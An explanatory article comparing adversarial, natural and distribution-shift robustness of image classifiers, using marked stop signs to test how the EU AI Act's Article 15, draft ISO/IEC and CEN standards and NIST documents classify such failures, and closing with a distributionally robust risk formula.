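# Where adversarial, natural and distribution-shift robustness overlap, and how regulators should classify the cases

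## The three kinds of robustness and what a threat model is

In machine learning, robustness is the ability of a system to keep performing when its data change. The change may affect an input, such as a photograph taken by a car's camera in fog, or the examples the system learned from. Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of robustness. Adversarial robustness concerns changes that someone makes in order to cause a failure. Natural robustness concerns disturbances that nobody chose, such as noise, blur or rain. Distribution-shift robustness concerns any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. Laws and technical standards for AI rely on similar categories, but many real failures fit more than one. Regulators therefore have to decide whether to classify cases by the attacker a system may face or by the kind of change its data may undergo.

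### What a classifier learns

An image classifier is a function that takes pixel values and returns one score for each possible class. A common last step, softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the class with the largest number becomes the output. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce a measure of error on labelled examples. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) built a small classifier of this kind for 17 common American road signs, and it labelled 91% of the test images correctly.

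That 91% holds only for images that resemble the training images. The training images are a sample from a far larger population of possible pictures, and the statistical pattern of that population is the training distribution. Nobody can write this distribution down. Developers have only the sample, and they discover its gaps when the model is given images unlike those in it. *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision* (2023) describes a model trained on sharp images and then given blurry ones, and adds that the cause of a mismatch is often much harder to identify than in this example.

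A perturbation is any change to an input, or to the data a model learns from, relative to a stated reference. Whether performance "holds" under a perturbation depends on choices the tester has to make beforehand. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) distinguish what should be robust from what it should be robust to, and add a threshold for how much loss is tolerable. The choice of what should be robust can change the test result. For a filter that picks safe videos for children, letting a harmful video through is worse than blocking a few good ones, so a test should not count both errors equally.

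Even when the measure is plain accuracy, people can disagree about how to judge robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares two hypothetical models. On altered data, the first drops from 80% to 75% accuracy and the second from 90% to 76%. The paper calls the first more robust because it lost 5 points rather than 14, but a buyer might reasonably prefer the second because it is still slightly more accurate on the altered data.

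### Three definitions and some overlapping names

*A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 380 papers, defines adversarial robustness as a model's ability to maintain its performance under attack. It describes adversarial perturbations as imperceptible, non-random changes that maximise the model's error. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example more broadly, as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. The attacker need not keep the change small or start from an existing picture.

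The standard example of a natural robustness problem is a degraded photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, altered a large set of test images with 15 computer-generated corruptions, including snow, fog, motion blur and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Distribution shift is a broader category. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, mention a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine, after which the images look different although nothing has corrupted them. They also mention film recommenders, whose suggestions change users' tastes and therefore the data the system later receives.

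The literature does not consistently separate natural robustness from distribution-shift robustness. Tocchetti and colleagues note that natural perturbations make the test data differ in distribution from the training data, and that authors use several overlapping terms for this condition. Tamponi and colleagues treat "distribution shift" as another name for natural robustness. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) uses "robustness to distribution shifts" to mean robustness to general transformations of an image.

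Taori and colleagues classify shifts differently. They call a shift natural only if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. This puts simulated fog in the same class as adversarial examples. Across 204 models, they found that robustness to the synthetic shifts carried over to the natural ones little or not at all. A good score on simulated fog, which another paper treats as a measure of natural robustness, is therefore only weak evidence of natural robustness as Taori and colleagues define it.

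The terms are clearer if "natural" refers to disturbances that nobody chose and "distribution shift" refers to any gap between training data and data in use. Under these definitions the two can overlap. For example, rain that is missing from the training set is both a natural disturbance and a distribution shift.

### One mark on a stop sign

A dark mark on a stop sign may be a weather stain, a sticker that a vandal put there for fun, or a patch that someone computed to make a classifier output the wrong label. Eykholt and colleagues set out to make such cases hard to tell apart. They designed stickers to mimic graffiti so that people would ignore them, and they show a sign with these stickers beside a photograph of real graffiti on a city stop sign.

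To compute the stickers, the researchers searched for a pattern that pushed the classifier towards "Speed Limit 45" from many distances and angles, and they confined the pattern to sticker-shaped regions. With an abstract black-and-white design, the classifier output Speed Limit 45 at all 15 combinations of distance and angle in the lab, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a car driving towards the sign. A version that looked like graffiti lettering produced that label in only two thirds of the lab images. For these tests, the researchers attacked their own classifier, with full knowledge of it, and cropped every image by hand. When they cropped roughly at random, the abstract design produced the intended label about 70% of the time.

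A classifier receives only pixels, so it gives the same output for identical images of a marked sign, however the mark got there. The kind of robustness involved, however, depends on the mark's origin. If rain and rust made the mark, the failure belongs to natural robustness. If someone computed the same mark to fool the classifier, it belongs to adversarial robustness. In either case, the failure also involves distribution shift if the training set held few marked signs. The vandal's sticker is hard to place as natural or adversarial, because a person chose it but had no classifier in mind.

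In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) come close to running this thought experiment. They trained an image generator on photographs of damaged and undamaged signs to add rust, fading, cracks and dirt to a clean sign. They then tried variations of the damage, 30 at a time and with growing strength, until a classifier changed its answer. This worked on 91% of the images in one dataset and 93% in another, averaged over eight classifiers. Thirty-two people rated the generated damage 3.66 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.17 for real signs.

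Training a classifier on the same computed damage raised its accuracy on signs with real damage from 90.1% to 95.4%, while training on generic blur, noise and weather effects reached 93.4%. In the study, this result counts as out-of-distribution generalisation. One paper therefore describes the same kind of marks in terms of attack, natural damage and distribution shift, with good reason each time.

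### Four questions inside one label

The trouble with the usual labels is that each answers several questions at once. It helps to ask them separately.

A change to the input may come from nature, from a person with some other purpose, or from a person who wants the system to fail. Its appearance may not show which. Etim and Szefer (2024), in *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, placed images of tree leaves on photographs of signs because a leaf gives an attacker "plausible deniability", since it could have blown there. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) does the same with patches of snow. An investigator who finds a leaf on a sign after a crash cannot tell from the leaf whether someone put it there deliberately.

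An adversarial change can be easy to see. Tocchetti and colleagues describe adversarial perturbations as imperceptible, but the stickers on Eykholt's sign are visible to anyone. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attacker would need an undetectable change and found no compelling example. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, and wind can knock it down too. The size of a change also depends on how it is measured. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most pictures it is a large change if the tester adds up the differences pixel by pixel.

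The selection rule is how a tester chooses among the possible changes, and it determines whether the test measures average or worst-case performance. The tester can choose at random, at a set percentile, or by searching for the worst change. Hendrycks and Dietterich pair averages with corruptions and worst cases with adversaries, but this is a convention that other researchers do not always follow. Taori and colleagues took groups of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people and scored each model on its worst frame in each group, with no attacker involved. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) studies adversaries that change an image only through natural variation.

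The leaf study shows why the selection rule should be listed separately. Etim and Szefer tried each leaf over a grid of positions, in several sizes and at eight angles. On the stop sign, the search found a maple leaf placement that made the classifier answer "Pedestrian Crossing" with 59% confidence, but no successful placement for an oak or poplar leaf. The search shows that a harmful placement exists, but not how often a falling leaf would land that way. Accuracy can be much lower on damage chosen by a search than on real damage. The baseline classifier of Irshad and colleagues got 90.1% of signs with real damage right, while an undefended classifier in the same study got 4.6% right when a search picked the damage. The test images differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of searching, but the images alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

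*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, separates attacks by whether the change enters during training or during use. Poisoning tampers with training, while evasion alters the inputs of a finished model. A backdoor usually needs both. An attacker could add photographs of stop signs with a certain sticker to the training set under the label "speed limit", then put that sticker on a real sign, where it would look like any other sticker.

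The table answers these questions for a mark of one fixed size, so the question of size drops out.

| Mark on the stop sign | Who or what chose it | Usual selection rule | When it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather stain | Nobody | Average over many signs | Use |
| Vandal's sticker | A person indifferent to classifiers | Average over many signs | Use |
| Computed patch | An attacker | Search for the worst case | Use |
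| Sticker as backdoor trigger | An attacker | The planted trigger only | Training and use |

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model states who might attack a system and what they are assumed to want, know and be able to change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes these assumptions as the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that a claim of robustness is not testable without a threat model. Unless the limits on an attack are set in advance, an attacker could defeat any system that reads signs by replacing the whole sign, and the inventors of a defence could rule out any successful attack afterwards.

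A threat model first specifies the attacker's goal. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks on availability, which stop a system from serving its users, attacks on integrity, which make it produce wrong outputs, and attacks on privacy, which extract information from it. Fooling a sign classifier is an attack on integrity. Such an attack may be targeted, where the attacker wants a specific wrong label such as "Speed Limit 45", or untargeted, where any wrong label will do.

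The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (full details of the model) to black-box (almost none), with grey-box in between. Capability covers what the attacker can alter: training examples, their labels, the model's parameters, its source code, or the inputs it receives in use. Access is how the attacker reaches the system, such as by standing next to the sign or by sending the model images and collecting its answers. NIST's taxonomy counts such queries as a capability, but access is worth stating separately because someone who can put a sticker on a sign may be unable to test it on the car's classifier first.

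The sign studies differ on nearly all of this. Eykholt and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who wants a particular wrong label and can alter the sign but not the background or the car. Irshad and colleagues assume an attacker who sees only the classifier's confidence scores and accepts any error. Etim and Szefer call their attacker black-box, though the search for the best leaf position still needs the model's output at every step. The success rates of 84.8% for stickers and 91% for computed rust therefore cannot be used to rank the two attacks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the general rule that success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across different ones.

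### Two ways of classifying

There are two ways to sort the cases. One is by threat model, which starts from the attacker. NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, does this by grouping attacks according to the stage of learning at which they occur and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It includes the computed patch among evasion attacks but leaves out the weather stain, because failures outside adversarial use are beyond its scope. A different rule has to cover the stain. Nolte and colleagues read the EU's AI Act in roughly this way, with cybersecurity covering deliberate causes and robustness covering the rest.

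Classification by type of perturbation groups cases by the change made to the input, as Hendrycks and Dietterich do with their list of corruptions. A stain, a sticker and a patch on a sign all belong to one class, surface marks, so nobody has to establish intent before choosing a test. However, the class does not determine how hard the test is. A classifier can pass when marks are drawn at random from a collection but fail when someone searches the same collection for marks that cause errors.

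Neither scheme works if it only names a category. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies systems that learn by trial and error, finds that broad labels such as "distributional shift" do not show which disturbances a robustness claim covers. It also finds that evidence from one combination of conditions does not establish robustness under another. A robustness claim about stop signs is incomplete in the same way unless it specifies its perturbation set (the changes it covers) and the selection rule the testers used.

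## Where the AI Act and the technical standards draw the lines

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them robust. Nolte and colleagues explain that a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product (such as a medical device, machine or toy) or a safety component of one, or if it poses a significant risk to people in areas such as education, employment or law enforcement. The Act does not define robustness. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but most are still drafts.

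The Act and the standards classify a marked stop sign differently. The sign is only an example for testing their wording, because the Act leaves most requirements for AI in cars to vehicle law.

### Paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 15

The first paragraph of *Article 15* in the European Commission's online copy of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's lifecycle. Two later paragraphs set separate rules for robustness and cybersecurity.

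Article 15(4), the robustness rule, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that come from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, and they may build in redundancy, such as a backup or fail-safe plan. For a car that reads signs, a stored map of stop signs would be such a backup, and it would help regardless of how a mark got onto a sign.

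Article 15(5), the cybersecurity rule, requires systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Under the same paragraph, technical solutions should, where appropriate, address data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws".

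Read literally, Article 15(5) has three conditions: there must be an attempt, it must come from an unauthorised third party, and it must exploit a vulnerability. An attacker's computed patch meets all three. The vandal's sticker fails the first because the vandal was not trying to alter any system's output. It therefore falls under Article 15(4) as an inconsistency in the environment. A harder case is a car owner who puts a computed patch on a sign to see what the car will do. The owner acts deliberately but may not be an unauthorised third party. Article 15(4) has no condition about intent, so it could also cover the owner's patch.

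Neither paragraph mentions distribution shift by name. A hospital's new X-ray machine is hardly an error or a fault, so the change in its images would have to count as an inconsistency in the environment. The article's closest rule covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, but it applies only to systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Nolte and colleagues point out that feedback loops can also affect a model with fixed parameters, since its outputs can change the world that supplies its data. They suggest that the general duty of accuracy in Article 15(1) may still require providers to address such loops.

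None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, set both dates. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the standards were late. They left the wording of Article 15 unchanged, as the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* shows.

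### A division by intent

Neither paragraph uses the words "intentional" or "unintentional". Nolte and colleagues infer the division from the contrast between faults that "occur" and "attempts" that someone makes, and they support it with the law's history. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission placed resistance to attacks under "technical robustness and safety" and did not mention cybersecurity. The Commission's 2020 white paper still listed such resistance under robustness and accuracy. The first draft of the Act moved it to cybersecurity in 2021.

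Recital 27 of the final law kept the older scheme. It summarises the expert group's principles and includes under "technical robustness" resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance. A provider would therefore treat the computed patch as a robustness problem under the recital but as a cybersecurity problem under Article 15. Recitals explain a law and are not strictly binding, so the article should prevail. Nolte and colleagues regard the recital's wording as a remnant of the drafting process.

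Researchers and lawyers therefore use "robustness" to mean different things. A laboratory that reports good adversarial robustness is offering evidence about what the Act calls cybersecurity. Tests with noise, blur or data from a new hospital would provide evidence about what the Act calls robustness.

The narrow meaning of "cybersecurity" also clashes with an older EU law, the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. That law defines cybersecurity as the activities needed to protect network and information systems, their users and other affected people from cyber threats. A cyber threat can be any circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt those systems. Nolte and colleagues read this as including accidents. Grime that disrupts a sign reader could then be a cyber threat under the 2019 law and a robustness problem under the AI Act.

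Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system certified under a Cybersecurity Act scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. Nolte and colleagues take this to suggest that the Cybersecurity Act's wider definition applies to the AI Act too, and they warn of regulatory ambiguity. The practical damage is probably limited, because a certificate that also covers accidents only goes further than Article 15(5) requires. However, it gives no presumption of compliance with Article 15(4), and a provider who relies on the wider definition could easily assume that it does.

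### Which duty is stricter

Article 15(4) requires a system to be "as resilient as possible", while Article 15(5) requires only that it be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues conclude from this wording that the robustness duty in Article 15(4) is stricter. They suggest this is because providers can mostly control accidental causes but have less control over outside attackers, who keep adapting.

The suggested reason is open to doubt. Providers do not control the weather, only how well they prepare for it, and they can prepare for many attacks too. The wording also allows another reading, in which "as possible" limits the duty to what a provider can achieve, while "resilient" has no such limit. But the next sentence of Article 15(5) requires only solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which favours the interpretation of Nolte and colleagues. The difference may still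 be small in practice, because both duties depend on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the Act's risk management rules allow some risk to remain.

If robustness is the stricter duty, providers must do more about real rust than about computed damage that looks like rust. Yet Irshad and colleagues found that computed damage can be far more harmful to their sign classifiers.

The paragraphs also differ in the measures they require. Article 15(4) covers technical and organisational measures, such as handing control to a human operator when conditions are bad. Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, although other EU laws on security, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, require both kinds. Nolte and colleagues note that this omission matters less because organisations that use a high-risk system must take both kinds of measures to ensure they use it as instructed.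 Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but covers cybersecurity only under the phrase "any other relevant performance metrics".

Whether someone intended a failure doesn't reliably show what weakness caused it. Article 15(5) refers to "AI specific vulnerabilities" without defining them. Nolte and colleagues propose treating a vulnerability as AI-specific if replacing the AI model with a system of human-written rules would remove it. The computed patch probably exploits such a vulnerability, because it relies on what the classifier learned. A bag over the sign does not, because a rule-based system couldn't read the covered sign either.

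The test does not refer to who caused the failure. Suppose a classifier has learned to treat certain dark marks as part of a speed limit sign. Either rust or an adversarial patch can trigger this weakness, and one repair might prevent both failures. The term "model flaws" in Article 15(5) could describe the weakness, but its meaning is unclear. Nolte and colleagues found no established counterpart in machine learning research and would limit the term to flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. On that reading, a single flaw could be relevant to both paragraphs, and a provider would have to document it under each.

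### Robustness "under any circumstances"

The international standards on neural networks start from a definition of robustness that does not depend on intent. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), ISO/IEC technical report TR 24029-1, counts an AI system as robust if it keeps performing as well as before "under any circumstances". The report mainly concerns changes in input data, but according to a note, the definition is broad so as not to exclude hardware failure and other causes. It covers every version of the marked sign.

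No system could satisfy the definition literally. The report makes it usable through a six-step procedure: testers state their robustness goals and metrics, plan the tests, run them, analyse the outcome, interpret it and decide whether the system met the goals. Two testers could follow these steps correctly and reach opposite verdicts on the same classifier if one planned tests for rain and the other for adversarial patches.

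The report discusses adversarial examples mostly as evidence of "built-in malfunctions" in deep neural networks, and adds that known countermeasures help only to a certain degree. Article 15(5) includes the same inputs in a list of attacks. Both descriptions can be true of the computed patch, since an attacker made it and it works because of a defect in the network. According to Genorma's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023), an entry in a catalogue of standards, the European standards bodies adopted the report unchanged in December 2023. As a technical report, it gives background and creates no presumption of compliance with the Act.

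### The intended domain and the training data

ISO/IEC 24029-3, a later part of the series, covers statistical tests. A draft dated 8 December 2025 (ISO, 2025) classifies robustness by the system's intended domain, the range of inputs its designers meant it to handle. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within that range, while out-of-distribution robustness concerns inputs from outside it or familiar inputs in different proportions.

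The draft's main example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Cheap microphones, distant background voices and rare technical words borrowed from English are in-domain problems. Austrian German is an out-of-distribution problem. So is a group of speakers that is 80% male when the designers expected equal numbers of men and women, even though the system may handle each speaker as well as before.

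This draft treats adversarial robustness as in-domain and describes adversarial examples as inputs with slight perturbations designed to cause an incorrect response. That is reasonable for slight changes, since a road sign with a few altered pixels is still a road sign. But the next paragraph of the draft defines distribution-shift robustness relative to the training data and gives "small changes in pixels intensity due to natural effects" as an example. The same slight change in brightness is therefore in-domain if someone designed it to cause an error, but a distribution shift if a passing cloud caused it.

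The draft is also inconsistent on this point. An earlier clause lists changes in lighting as an example of a perturbation inside the domain of a vision system that works in daylight, and the passing cloud fits that example too.

Both labels can be correct because the intended domain depends on what the designers planned for, while the training distribution depends on what the model learned from. A stained stop sign is within the intended domain of any sensible outdoor sign reader, but it can still be a distribution shift. This is a problem because the draft requires testers to document whether the property they are assessing is in-domain or out-of-distribution, and they cannot record both.

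Adversarial tests cause a similar difficulty because the draft defines them as in-domain but also lists them as examples of a method for testing out-of-domain performance. That method measures the drop in performance between in-domain and out-of-domain data, and a system counts as robust if the drop stays below a threshold.

The draft gives more useful guidance on how to test. It requires developers to specify in advance which perturbations a system should withstand, and to set and justify thresholds. They must test perturbations separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations, such as rain at dusk. How the perturbations are selected depends on the test method. ISO describes tests that add random typing errors and count the failures, methods that estimate the probability of a rare failure, and searches for harmful changes up to a fixed maximum size. A system could pass the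 first kind of test and fail the last, so buyers need to know which kind was used, and a certificate that recorded only "in-domain robustness" would omit this.

### Adversarial examples without an adversary

prEN 18282, a draft European standard on cybersecurity, supports Article 15(5). It comes from CEN and CENELEC, the bodies that the Commission asked to write standards for the Act. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, relative to a typical or expected input, that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The definition does not mention an attacker, a purpose or a design, so an image of a sign with a small weather stain meets it if the stain makes the classifier misread the sign.

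The draft's statement of scope follows the wording of the Act, in which adversarial examples are "inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The draft therefore contains both a definition by effect and a definition by purpose. A note to the definition helps to reconcile them, since it describes adversarial attacks as relying on "carefully crafting or selecting" adversarial examples. An attacker can select an example by finding one that already exists. For instance, someone could photograph hundreds of weathered signs, keep the one picture that the classifier misreads, and submit it to the system.

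On this reading, the draft distinguishes an adversarial example, which is a harmful input that can arise without anyone creating it, from an attack, which requires someone to attempt, for example, to alter an asset or use it without authorisation. The draft defines model evasion as an attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on certain inputs, and sets no limit on the size of the change. Separate terms are clearer than a single label for both, provided that readers notice the distinction, but many will assume that an adversarial example implies an adversary.

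The draft's other definitions bring some of the confusion back. It defines a cybersecurity incident as any event that compromises, or could compromise, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, whether or not there is an attacker. If a wrong output counts as a loss of integrity, the weather stain could cause a cybersecurity incident. But the draft's definition of cybersecurity for AI systems concerns "malicious third parties", a phrase for which it cites recital 76 of the Act. Article 15(5) uses "unauthorised" instead of "malicious". A researcher who puts a patch on a public sign without permission, in order to warn the manufacturer, is unauthorised but not malicious.

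### The stop sign under each text

The table applies these definitions to five versions of the sign and assumes the classifier misreads each one. The fourth case is new and follows from the word "selecting". ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 has no column because its definition covers every row.

| Mark on the stop sign | AI Act | Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Adversarial example in prEN 18282? | Attack in prEN 18282? |
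|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather stain | Article 15(4) | In-domain if the designers planned for dirty signs; also a distribution shift if the training data lacked them | Yes, if small | No |
| Vandal's sticker | Article 15(4) | As for the weather stain | Yes, if small | No |
| Computed patch | Article 15(5) | In-domain, as an adversarial example, if slight | Yes, if small | Yes, model evasion |
| Natural stain that an attacker finds and uses | Article 15(5) | Unclear, since nobody designed the mark | Yes, if small | Yes, model evasion |
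| Sticker as backdoor trigger | Article 15(5), as data poisoning | No category of its own | Yes, if small | Yes, data poisoning |

The attacker's use of a natural stain is also hard to classify under the Act. It fits the opening words of Article 15(5), because someone is trying to alter the system's output, but not the Act's description of adversarial examples, because nobody designed the stain. The Act may still cover the attack, since the list in Article 15(5) is not exhaustive, according to Nolte and colleagues.

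The condition "if small" causes more trouble because neither draft provides a way to decide whether a visible change, such as Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, is small. Under a strict reading, both definitions of an adversarial example would exclude the stickers, which are the best-known physical attack on a sign classifier. The stickers would still count as model evasion in prEN 18282. The ISO/IEC draft has no equivalent term, so a tester could leave them out of an adversarial test and still follow the text.

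### Separate working groups

Separate working groups of JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, are writing the European standards for the two paragraphs. Working Group 5, on cybersecurity, wrote prEN 18282. According to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, robustness belongs to Working Group 4, on "foundational and societal aspects", and is item 7 of the Commission's request for standards. The ISO/IEC draft comes from a third group, in the international committee on AI.

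Work on the cybersecurity text is well ahead of work on robustness. The text's public enquiry, in which outsiders can comment on a draft, ran until 15 July 2026 in Germany, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from DIN, the German standards body. Robustness became a separate project only on 4 August 2026, when work began on part 5 of the planned prEN 18229 series. DIN's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists no draft text.

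Part 2 of that series previously covered both accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards office, listed parts 1 to 3 as logging, transparency and human oversight. Some records are only partly updated. DIN's German entry for part 2 still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary about transparency, so anyone who looks for the robustness standard by its title will find the wrong document.

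The duty with the stricter wording thus has the less developed standard. Working Group 5 has also settled on a draft definition of an adversarial example, while Working Group 4 has not yet published its text on robustness. If a weather stain meets this definition but is not part of an attack, the robustness standard needs to cover it. Otherwise, each group may leave it to the other.

The timetable leaves little time to fix such problems. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the standards for the Act, aiming to have them ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the bodies would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. An inconsistent definition could therefore remain in the first published version of a standard even if reviewers had noticed it.

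By late October 2026, the Act had one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament. The unfinished standards include prEN 18282 and the robustness part. Voting on the international draft, ISO/IEC 24029-3, has closed, but ISO still lists it as under development. Providers can use any of these texts as guidance, but no standard yet gives them a presumption of compliance for robustness or cybersecurity.

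### The American documents

NIST's taxonomy of attacks roughly matches Article 15(5), since it leaves out accidental causes. In January 2023 NIST also published a more general, voluntary document, the AI Risk Management Framework, which is organised by the qualities of a trustworthy system.

The framework puts robustness under "valid and reliable" and defines it as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances", a more modest aim than "any circumstances". It puts adversarial examples and data poisoning under "secure and resilient". This division resembles the one in Article 15, except that resilience in the framework covers unexpected events and changes in the environment as well as hostile use. A stained sign can therefore come under both headings, while the computed patch belongs mainly under "secure and resilient".

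For the stain, organisations following the framework should document how far a system's performance extends beyond the conditions in which they developed it. For the patch, they should evaluate security and resilience, and NIST's taxonomy lists attacks to consider. The taxonomy has no equivalent list of stains, weather and worn paint, so organisations have to find one elsewhere or write their own.

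## One formula for all three kinds, and what it leaves out

The laws and standards differ mainly over which circumstances a system has to withstand. A single formula can express all of those choices:

R(f, U) = sup { E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)] : Q ∈ U }

Here f is the classifier, x is an input such as a photograph of a road sign, and y is the correct label. The loss ℓ measures how bad an answer is, and in its simplest form is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Q is a probability distribution over labelled inputs, so it specifies how often each kind of picture turns up. E_Q is the average over inputs from Q, which with the simple loss is the error rate. U is the set of distributions that the tester wants to cover. The supremum, sup, is in effect the largest average loss across the distributions in U.

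Suppose a sign classifier gets 9% of signs wrong on clear days, 20% in fog and 35% at night. If U contains those three distributions, R is 35%. A classifier is robust if R stays low.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) start from this formula in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. They want one guarantee that works whether the data change because the mix of inputs drifts, the system moves to a new domain, or someone attacks it.

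### Choosing the set

For natural robustness, U can contain a single distribution, such as the test photographs with simulated fog of a fixed strength. R is then the average loss in fog, because there is nothing to maximise over. The benchmark of Hendrycks and Dietterich has 75 such distributions (15 corruptions at five levels). They averaged the results, while the supremum would give the result for the most harmful distribution.

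For distribution shift, U can again have one member if the tester already has data from the new setting, such as images from a hospital's new X-ray machine. Developers often don't have such data, in which case they can let U be a ball around the training distribution P, meaning every distribution within some distance of P.

The choice of distance determines which shifts the formula covers. Sinha and colleagues explain that one family, the f-divergences, suits cases where the possible inputs stay the same and only their frequencies change, as when more men use a speech recogniser than its designers expected. A ball based on the Wasserstein distance also contains distributions with inputs that never occurred in training.

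For adversarial robustness, researchers usually write something that looks different:

E_P[ max { ℓ(f(x + δ), y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } ]

The attacker takes each input x from the ordinary distribution P and adds the most harmful change δ of size at most ε. The maximum is inside the average because the attacker chooses a separate change for each input. In the general formula, the maximum is outside the average, and the attacker would choose one whole distribution. But the two expressions agree if U is the right kind of Wasserstein ball.

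### Why small attacks form a Wasserstein ball

The Wasserstein distance compares two collections of images by pairing each image in the first with one in the second so that the combined distance between partners is as small as possible. A number p determines how the distances are combined. For p = 1, the result is their average. For p = 2, it is the square root of the average squared distance, so long distances count for more. As p grows towards infinity, only the longest distance counts, and the result is the Wasserstein-infinity distance, W∞.

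With p = 1, an attacker with 100 photographs and a budget of 1 could leave 99 of them alone and move the last one by 100. With p = 2, the attacker could move the last one by 10. Under W∞, no photograph can move by more than 1, which is the rule for the per-image attacker. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, state that two distributions are within ε in W∞ exactly when some matching moves no probability mass by more than ε.

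The equality then follows in two steps. First, if the attacker replaces every image with its worst version within ε, the altered images form a new distribution. Matching each image with its altered version shows that this distribution lies in the W∞ ball, so the worst case over the ball is at least as bad as the per-image attack. Second, every image in any distribution in the ball has a partner in P no more than ε away, so its loss cannot exceed the worst loss within ε of that partner. Averaging over all the images shows that the worst case over the ball is no worse than the per-image attack. Both steps assume that the labels stay fixed while the images move.

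Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, proved the first half for every p and equality for p = ∞. Pydi and Jog found that the equality also needs some technical conditions, because the adversarial risk is not well defined for certain oddly shaped decision regions. They accept that ignoring this problem may be harmless in applied work, but note that it has led to incorrect proofs in theoretical papers.

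For finite p, the ball is larger, so the attacker is stronger. Sinha and colleagues use such a ball, which limits the average size of the changes, and their guarantees cover only small to moderate changes. Training against a theoretically stronger attacker does not always produce a better model. When Staib and Jegelka trained classifiers of handwritten digits against several attackers, the model trained against an ordinary per-image attacker was the best at resisting a test attack. They suspect that their method did not always find the worst distribution.

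### Between the average and the worst case

Average loss can be low even if a model fails badly on a rare change, and worst-case loss may depend on a change that almost never happens. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues define a measure that ranges from one to the other. They draw random changes δ, raise each loss to the power q, average the results and take the q-th root. With q = 1, this is the average loss. As q grows, larger losses count for more, and in the limit the measure equals the largest loss. If nine of ten equally likely changes cause a loss of 0 and the tenth a loss of 10, the measure is 1 for q = 1, about 7.9 for q = 10, and 10 in the limit.

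Their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, show that the ranking of two models can depend on q. One model had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, in which a search alters the training images to make them as hard as possible. On random changes, the ordinary model had the lower average loss, 0.45 against 0.73. By q = 10 its loss was already higher, at 0.84 against 0.73, and under attack it rose to 18.1, against 1.4 for the adversarially trained model.

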